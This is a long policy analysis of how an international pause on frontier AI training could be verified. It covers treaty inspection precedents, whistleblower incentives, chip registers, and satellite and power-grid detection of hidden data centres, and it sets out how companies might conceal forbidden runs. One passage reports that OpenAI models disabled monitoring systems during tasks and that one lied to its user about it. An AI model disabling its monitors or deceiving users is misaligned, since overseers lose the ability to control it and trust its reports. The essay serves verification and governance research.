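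To check the ban, the United States and China would place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers and projects that are hard to tell apart from forbidden research. The two countries would also interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Keeping track of several hundred people is feasible, but a researcher's job title does not show whether they do forbidden research outside work.

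These auditors would find it easier to recognize violations than whole-lab inspectors would. Whole-lab inspectors have to separate permitted from forbidden progress every day, because companies keep developing AI within limits. Under MIRI's draft, any serious work on making general models more capable is suspicious. The auditors would also have fewer new secrets to take home.

The draft has two weaknesses that a government could exploit. It lets the researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but few researchers would report their own government while an official listened. It also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter to national security and uses more automated monitoring there instead. Neither country's military would be likely to accept the treaty without this exception, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of these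 sites.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) concedes that verifying the research ban "looks pretty hard" and calls it one of the plan's weak points.

### Missile factories and missile bases

Supporters of inspections often point to the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

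These inspectors learned little about how the other side built missiles because they stayed outside the factory. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to hold a missile. These checks worked because missiles are large and have to leave through a gate, whereas a trained model can be sent out over a cable or used inside the data centre. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think these measurements would provide some clues but not reasonable assurance.

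The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) relied more on short visits. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at places such as storage sites. Inspectors gave notice of a visit but named the site only after they had landed. At a missile base, they could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

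A quota like this would work much less well for AI, because a training run may end before inspectors visit, while a missile base that breaks the rules will probably still be breaking them months later. Suppose China has 50 declared data centres large enough for a forbidden run and American inspectors may make ten visits a year. They would make two or three visits during a 90-day run, so if they chose sites at random, they would have about a 5% chance of visiting the right one in time. Inspectors would need either to be stationed permanently at the largest sites or to have continuous records they could examine later.

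The first START treaty, signed in 1991, offers a better model for those records. Each side had to give the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, and the equipment and formatting information needed to read it. An AI agreement could similarly require companies to supply whatever inspectors need to understand the logs.

Visits under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. An AI agreement that depended on visits could similarly fail over a dispute unrelated to AI.

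### Challenge inspections

No state has used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how well the procedure works against a state that resists. Inspectors could arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice, though three-quarters of the treaty's executive council can block a request they consider frivolous or abusive.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power. The three researchers therefore want unexplained changes in computing data to trigger an inspection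 automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The two countries would still have to agree on how large a change should trigger an inspection.

The convention also lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors can still take samples and look for traces of a nerve agent. At an AI company, the papers and computers are the evidence, so the same protections would leave inspectors with very little to inspect.

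### National inspectors and international ones

Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote their comparison after a two-day workshop in April 2026 organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They used the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other, and 4.9% relied on inspectors from an institution such as the IAEA. In treaties with many members, 47.4% relied on inspectors from an institution.

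Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits to investigate anything odd. They propose a new organisation for this, rather than adding AI to the IAEA's duties.

The historical pattern supports their design less strongly than the ratio suggests. By their percentages, only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms used institutional inspectors, so the comparison rests on few cases. Many of the two-party treaties were Cold War agreements about missiles, where inspectors could verify compliance with a visit, while the IAEA has to watch nuclear material at more than 1,300 facilities and could hardly do so without cameras. The difference may come from what the inspectors were checking as much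 as from who employed them. The pattern also does not show that remote monitoring caught more violations.

Judging by past agreements, one limited to the United States and China would probably use national inspectors, whom their own governments would trust. But if the two governments disagreed, a third country, or a company such as A, would have to decide which to believe. An international body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Teams that combine national and international inspectors might offer some of both advantages.

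### Counting missiles and reading code

To tell whether a research project is forbidden, an inspector has to understand it, and so learns much of what the company wanted to protect. Hiding a few sensitive parts of the project won't solve this problem. It is probably the most important difference between inspecting AI research and counting warheads, which an inspector can do without learning how to build one.

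Weapons inspectors also mostly look for things that have no innocent explanation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a model that writes cyberweapons. An inspector who finds a new training method may therefore face months of argument about what it is for, whereas one who finds an SS-20 missile has found a violation.

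It is also harder to confirm that a model has been destroyed. Inspectors can verify a missile's destruction by watching it being cut up, but if B deletes a model's weights in front of them, B may still have a copy elsewhere.

AI inspectors would also need scarcer skills than nuclear or chemical inspectors. Inspectors at the IAEA and at the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules for chemical inspections have barely changed since 1997, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change enough every 6 to 24 months that AI inspectors would have to keep revising their rules. A government could borrow engineers from its own AI companies, but the other side would then be admitting people with ties to both a foreign state and a commercial rival.

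### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After their meeting in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say which incidents would count, what information each side would share or when the channel would open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Such reports could help inspectors later, but they would not reveal a secret training run that caused no incident.

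The United States is cooperating with China on AI in limited ways while trying to stay ahead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers an interview Bessent gave after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American labs needed to keep their technological lead. A government working this hard to keep chips from China is unlikely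 to let Chinese officials read Anthropic's code soon.

China's first response to the American calls for a slowdown was hostile. Asked about them on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He may also have been reacting to the call in Amodei's essay for continued limits on chip sales to China. The next day, Guo said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

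By 28 September, China was calling its AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. China also opposed the new American chip rules.

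None of these statements mentions inspections or a limit on training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He also told the panel quoted by VOA that China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid any agreement that would keep it in second place.

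Foreign inspectors could build on China's domestic rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a flexible system of compulsory model registration and testing, which Chinese regulators have developed over four years. These regulators already receive information from developers, so they could help foreign inspectors find the right records, though American inspectors would not want to depend on them.

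A joint trial would be a modest next step. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured one of the other country's nuclear tests to compare their methods. The United States and China could hold a similar trial in a data centre that trains only openly published models. One side would run several jobs, including one that broke an agreed limit, and the other side's inspectors would try to find it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. In this trial, however, neither country would have to reveal a secret, and both would learn how often their inspectors miss a violation.

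## Hidden projects and the insiders who might report them

Embedded evaluators, foreign inspectors and visitors from a rival all depend on the company they are checking for much of what they see. To break its six-month cap of 10^26 FLOP while company B's staff were in its offices, company A would have to keep the work, the records or the people who know about it away from them. There is a check for each of these methods, but some checks work only if an employee is willing to talk.

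### Ways to deceive people inside a company

A could move the work to a site it has not declared, to an affiliate, or to a contractor that rents chips in its own name. B's people could then watch A's declared data centres for six months and see nothing wrong. The agreement should therefore cover affiliates and contractors, and inspectors should be able to follow money and staff as well as computing jobs. A forbidden run needs about 16,000 chips for the full six months. At $2 per chip per hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, renting them would cost about $140 million. Ordinary financial auditors ignore errors too small to matter to investors, and $140 million might be that small at a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year, so inspectors would need to look for smaller discrepancies than auditors do. A company can also forge its accounts, but this is harder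 if the employees who handle them have a safe way to report it.

A could also restrict knowledge of the project to a small group. This looks much like normal security, since AI companies keep many projects secret from most of their staff. An inspector could ask for a list of all restricted projects, with the number of people and chips assigned to each, and choose a few to examine in full. If A left a project off the list but ran it at a declared site, some chips there would be in use but not assigned to any listed project. Secrecy also limits how many people can work on the project. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A company that gave the same job to 30 people would probably take much longer, unless AI agents could replace the rest.

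A could hide forbidden work without a secret building or team by giving it a permitted label. It could describe a training run as answering customers, or research on a more capable model as safety research. To catch this, inspectors have to ignore the labels and examine the code and results of a random sample of jobs. They can also ask whether the stated purpose makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to use $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

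In a post on covert projects, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a stricter check. Companies would have to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP and submit its code. Inspectors, probably using software, would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and would treat any other method as evidence of forbidden research. This might work under the near-total halt MIRI proposes. But A and B's agreement lets research continue, so new methods would appear constantly and inspectors would soon stop treating them as suspicious.

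Finally, A could admit inspectors but delay or narrow what they see. The agreement can set a deadline for each type of request. It can also require A to give inspectors a daily cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code computed from the records that no longer matches if anyone changes them. A then couldn't use a delay to rewrite the logs unnoticed. Inspectors should also count refusals and late answers, because twenty late answers about the same group of chips are much more suspicious than one. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a state is breaking the rules if it won't cooperate, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. Without this presumption, a company with something to hide would always rather argue about access than allow an inspection.

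### When AI agents do much of the research

As AI agents take over research, a secret project needs fewer people, so fewer people could report it. Baker and colleagues expect some to remain, including managers, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and whoever oversees the agents. But a technician who replaces faulty chips may not know what the chips are being used to train.

MIRI's plan for enforcing its research ban also relies on few people having the right skills. The post's guess is that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. The post acknowledges that verification would be harder once AI systems do the research, and gives this as one of the main reasons to reach an agreement soon. It assumed that AI was not yet driving progress, which is doubtful now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's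 model-building work.

AI agents leave more records than people do. Two researchers can agree on a plan over lunch, but agents mostly coordinate in writing, on systems that the company can log. No team of inspectors could read all of those records. Under a compute cap, inspectors could ignore nearly all of the small jobs, but under a ban on research, even a small experiment can be a violation.

The records may also become harder to understand. Today's agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" often shows what they are trying to do. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so that they can think for longer before producing each piece of this text. The models may then write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called earlier press coverage of the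 change "confused", but he too worries about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as witnesses. A rule could require companies to train them to refuse to help with violations and to report any they notice. A company could undo this training, but it would need people to do so, and those people could report it. Current models are probably not reliable enough for this. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions two cases that OpenAI disclosed in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

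### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States have kept much larger projects than a training run secret from each other. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Around the time they signed it, Soviet leaders began to greatly expand their biological weapons programme, much of it under a new organisation called Biopreparat.

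Biopreparat was officially a civilian body that made medicines and vaccines. It did make some, which gave it a legitimate explanation for its laboratories, equipment and staff. Its managers told new recruits cover stories about defence against disease, and most employees knew only their own part of the work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

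The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service took away hospital records. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

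An insider did the most to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force. He was the first senior scientist from the programme to reach the West. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts used up the time with long speeches and meals, kept some rooms closed, and at one site tried to stop a visitor from using a torch in an unlit test chamber. At another, a member of staff let slip to the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox, which international rules allowed at only one Soviet site, in Moscow. The Soviet government still denied everything, but Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in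 1992 that the programme had existed.

Alibek had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, which made his own work seem justified. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites and saw that they had long since stopped making such weapons. That led him to change sides, and he left for the United States the following year. If A's engineers visit B on a staff exchange and find that B is keeping the agreement, they too may be less willing to excuse cheating at home.

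### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme while admitting inspectors. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check that the declared reactor fuel was still there. At the time, the agency in practice inspected only the places and materials that a state had declared. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on enriching uranium in buildings on the same site that the inspectors did not enter.

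Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program grew after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, and lasted about ten years. By the end it employed several thousand people under a code name that suggested a petrochemical project. One of its methods for enriching uranium dated from the Manhattan Project. Other countries had long abandoned this method as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

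After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programmes and give inspectors access to any site. Iraq's first declarations omitted the enrichment work. An Iraqi engineer who had fled to American forces then described it, and satellite images showed crews moving large equipment. In June 1991 inspectors followed a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within two weeks, but it still hid a 1990 plan to build a bomb quickly out of the reactor fuel that the IAEA had been checking. The plan came out in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

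The IAEA later gained wider rights in many countries, including the right to visit undeclared sites and test for traces of nuclear material. An AI agreement that let inspectors see only declared jobs would have the same weakness as the old system.

Two cases are not much evidence, and both programmes were eventually exposed. In both, routine inspection found nothing or did not exist, and the decisive information came from people who had already left the country. Neither defector's account was enough without inspectors who could go and look, and in Iraq they could do so only because the country had lost a war. An AI company has far less power over its staff than the Soviet or Iraqi state had, and its employees can quickly move to a competitor, but it could also do its secret work with far fewer people.

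### The odds that somebody reports

Suppose that N people know about a violation and each has a probability q of reporting it while the agreement lasts. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them reports is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each insider has an independent 1% chance of reporting a hidden project, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. It would be 94% with the 287 people credited on GPT-4, and 57% with the 85 whom OpenAI listed as core contributors. By this estimate, a company that can do the work with a tenth of the people would be much harder to catch.

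The formula fits the Soviet case very badly. If 30,000 people had each had a 1% chance of reporting in those 14 years, the chance that nobody would report was practically zero. Most of them did not know what they were part of, so N was smaller than the number of people employed. Those who did know had nobody safe to tell and all faced the same security service, which kept q far below 1% for all of them.

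People inside an AI company would not decide independently whether to report a violation. They have the same managers, hear the same rumours about what happened to the last person who spoke up, and often hold shares that would lose value if the violation became public. Each may wait for somebody else to go first. The company would also staff a secret project with people it expects to keep quiet.

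Suppose, for example, that q is 1.9% in half of all companies, where staff trust the reporting channel, and 0.1% in the other half, where they are afraid. The average q is still 1%.

| Insiders who know | Chance of a report if q is 1% everywhere | Chance if q is 1.9% or 0.1%, depending on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 17% |
| 200 | 87% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 82% |

Even these figures are probably too high, because people are more likely to be afraid to report at a company that intends to cheat. If they are afraid, the chance that at least one of 200 insiders reports would be only 18%.

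Researchers disagree about how far to rely on insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, citing strong precedent. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these methods is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The Soviet and Iraqi records fit the more cautious view better.

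### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. According to the letter the three later published, Wang coined the word "pacing".

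The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information published a story about the change that made Astra's reasoning harder to see, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including the three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

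OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders write that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the investigation found a serious breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the researchers' letter. OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company has not published details. A spokeswoman said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

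The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Balesni says managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, although he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt. Wang was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access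 itself. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it cannot publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect, and messages that no longer exist can't be used to clear anyone. But because OpenAI gave its reasons orally and withheld the details, outsiders can't check its account. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far it hasn't. Later in October it announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

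The effect on other employees is much the same whichever account is true. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so OpenAI's denial can't reassure its staff. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Wang said she feared that employees would not dare to tell auditors what is really going on. These claims come from people in a dispute with their former employer, but the fear is plausible, and it would simultaneously make hundreds of people less likely to report a hidden project.

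On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter also describes a warning from two employees. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, they had reportedly told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, letting employees report concerns only to the company's own managers is not enough, even when employees are willing to do so.

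Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A pacing agreement could include such rules, listing the subjects that any employee may discuss with an inspector and the channels they may use, and forbidding the company to search phones or accounts for evidence of these conversations. Employees would then know before speaking whether they were breaking a rule.

### What the law protects

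Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that this left AI employees unprotected because the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to. Employees would face the same gap under a voluntary pacing agreement, because a company that trains a forbidden model breaks a promise to its rivals but may not break any law.

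California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a law specifically for frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids a developer to punish a protected employee who reports, on reasonable grounds, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who reported informed of their response. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, almost nobody can prove retaliation.

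The law covers few people, however. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. It does not cover an accountant who sees an unexplained invoice for chips, or a contractor who installs them, although they are among the people most likely to know about an undeclared site. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a secret training run could not count on its protection.

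Companies could close part of this gap themselves. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If A wrote its pacing commitment into that framework, secretly breaking the commitment would probably also break state law. An older California statute protects any employee who reports a breach of law to the authorities, so the accountant would have some protection too.

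The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it was still pending in early November. Even this bill would not clearly cover reports of a broken agreement between companies, unless the violation also created a danger.

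Securities law may be more useful than either. A company that tells investors it has delayed a training run, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, could be committing fraud if the statement is false. Federal law bars retaliation against employees who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

### Rewards and private interviews

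Baker and colleagues report that the SEC awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Rewards on that scale could make up for the shares and salary that a whistleblower stands to lose. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for reports that can be independently confirmed, so that employees gain nothing by inventing them. They also list asylum or refugee status as a possible incentive.

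Baker and colleagues' main proposal addresses employees' fear of being caught reporting. An employer can watch its offices, tamper with work computers and notice who has installed an encrypted messaging app. Under the proposal, the company would send all its relevant employees, at regular intervals, to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell which employees had reported something.

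The visits need not take much time. Interviewing 600 relevant employees for half an hour each per quarter would take about 23 hours a week in a single room. Suppliers are harder to cover, because companies such as the chip manufacturer TSMC and the cloud company AWS each have around 100,000 employees. Inspectors would have to choose whom to interview there and rely on anonymous online channels for the rest.

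The interviews can also produce useful evidence from employees who don't know of any violation. Each employee would read the part of the company's declaration that concerns their own work. They would read it on a computer that the company provides and both sides supervise, with the screen turned away from the supervisors. An engineer might read that a group of chips was used to serve customers in March and remember using it for something else. The inspector sees only the employee's answer, not the declaration, and a hash confirms that the company has shown everyone the same declaration.

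To protect trade secrets, the company and the inspectors would agree on the questions in advance. Employees could tell the company what the inspectors had asked, so it would find out if they were trying to learn its methods. This is a little risky, since a manager who is allowed to ask employees about the questions can also pressure them about their answers. It would be safer for employees to report improper questions to a neutral body.

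A could try to send only impostors or people who know nothing. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and public profiles, and test whether people know what their supposed jobs require. Anyone A sent under a false description would also be a new witness who could report the deception.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these methods don't reliably catch a company that gives the secret work to a few loyal people and coaches them for the interviews. But the interviews would also include the people around them. Someone who has never heard of the secret run may know that a colleague stopped coming to meetings in March, or that a block of chips disappeared from the queue, and may see no reason to hide it.

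## Finding hidden computers and checking declared ones

If an employee remembers that a block of chips disappeared from the queue, an inspector with a list of every chip the company owns can follow this up much faster. Inspectors on site also need such a list, whether they are visitors from a rival, embedded evaluators or a team doing a whole-lab inspection, because they could miss a training run in a building they don't know about. To check for other sites, they need a total that doesn't come from the company, and chips are the best thing to count.

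AI chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI training. Data and algorithms are only files, and Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has too many other uses. The chips are specialised and expensive, and a large training run needs many of them. Company A would need about 32,000 to complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts (kW) each, including their share of the servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts (MW), about as much as 37,000 American homes.

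### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to its data centre.

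Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips could do about 30 forbidden runs at once, though no single owner is likely to have them all. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch has identified the data centres for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres.

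An inspector could use such records to test company A's declaration. Suppose they show that A and its affiliates received 215,000 chips. A declares 200,000 and can prove that it scrapped or resold 3,000, which leaves 12,000 unexplained. Those chips would need about eight months to complete a forbidden run, and the agreement lasts only six. But if A combined them with 4,000 declared chips that it falsely described as serving customers, it could finish within the six months. Inspectors therefore need to treat an unexplained gap as serious well before it includes enough chips for a whole run.

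They also have to confirm that the declared chips exist and are where A says they are. They could pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Baker and colleagues propose sampling chips this way from manufacture to destruction, with cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. There is a precedent in the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks some arms exports before and after delivery to make sure the buyer is who it claims to be.

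Smuggling is the most obvious way around a register. In a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate, 140,000, is more than four times what company A needs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking for unexplained surges in customs records and large payments to chip suppliers, but acknowledges that buyers can hide behind shell companies, make chips locally or use older ones.

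Local chip manufacturing matters most in an agreement between the United States and China. If company B buys chips from a Chinese manufacturer, American inspectors have to rely on that manufacturer's records, and the Chinese government may want B to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. Two governments might agree to this in a long-term treaty, but probably not for a six-month pause.

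### Satellites, heat and electricity

A hidden data centre still has to get rid of its heat. At 1 kW per chip, the lower of Koopmanschap and Barten's assumptions, 10,000 chips draw about 10 MW. Cooling them takes cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 chips needs only air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

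In a test, a satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their 10 MW threshold depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better, since they have sharper images and can combine them with other information.

Infrared images could reveal heat from a building that looks ordinary, but Company A could put the data centre underground or pump the heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten say that, with this sort of concealment, nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes A's 32,000. Satellites would probably expose A if it were careless, but B shouldn't treat images that show nothing suspicious as proof that A has no hidden site. But hiding a site also creates witnesses. Baker and colleagues point out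 that few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and their employees could report the project.

Inspectors could also look for hidden sites in electricity records, because a data centre's demand hardly changes, while most buildings use much less power at night. A constant load of 45 MW would be easy to find, and inspectors would have a manageable number of similar customers to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, though this was probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern of demand, and the US government has identified 137 of them. To find a 0.1 MW load, which is about 100 chips, inspectors would have to sort through millions of commercial customers.

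The method also needs an honest utility, and A could avoid the grid by generating its own power or putting the data centre inside a power station.

### Splitting a run between sites

Distributed training weakens both methods. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly, so companies put them in one place. Newer techniques let groups of chips work separately for longer between updates. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that eight groups had trained a small language model about as well as usual while exchanging 500 times less data. Nobody has shown publicly that this works equally well for a frontier model, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) assumes that it will, so that its proposals would still work if it did.

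Company A could divide the forbidden run in several ways:

| Hidden chips | Power at 1.4 kW per chip | What they could do | Would satellites find them if A made no effort to hide them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 at one site | 45 MW | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | Very probably |
| 16,000 at one site | 22 MW | 10^26 FLOP in six months | Very probably |
| 16,000 at three sites | 7.5 MW per site | 10^26 FLOP in six months | Perhaps not |
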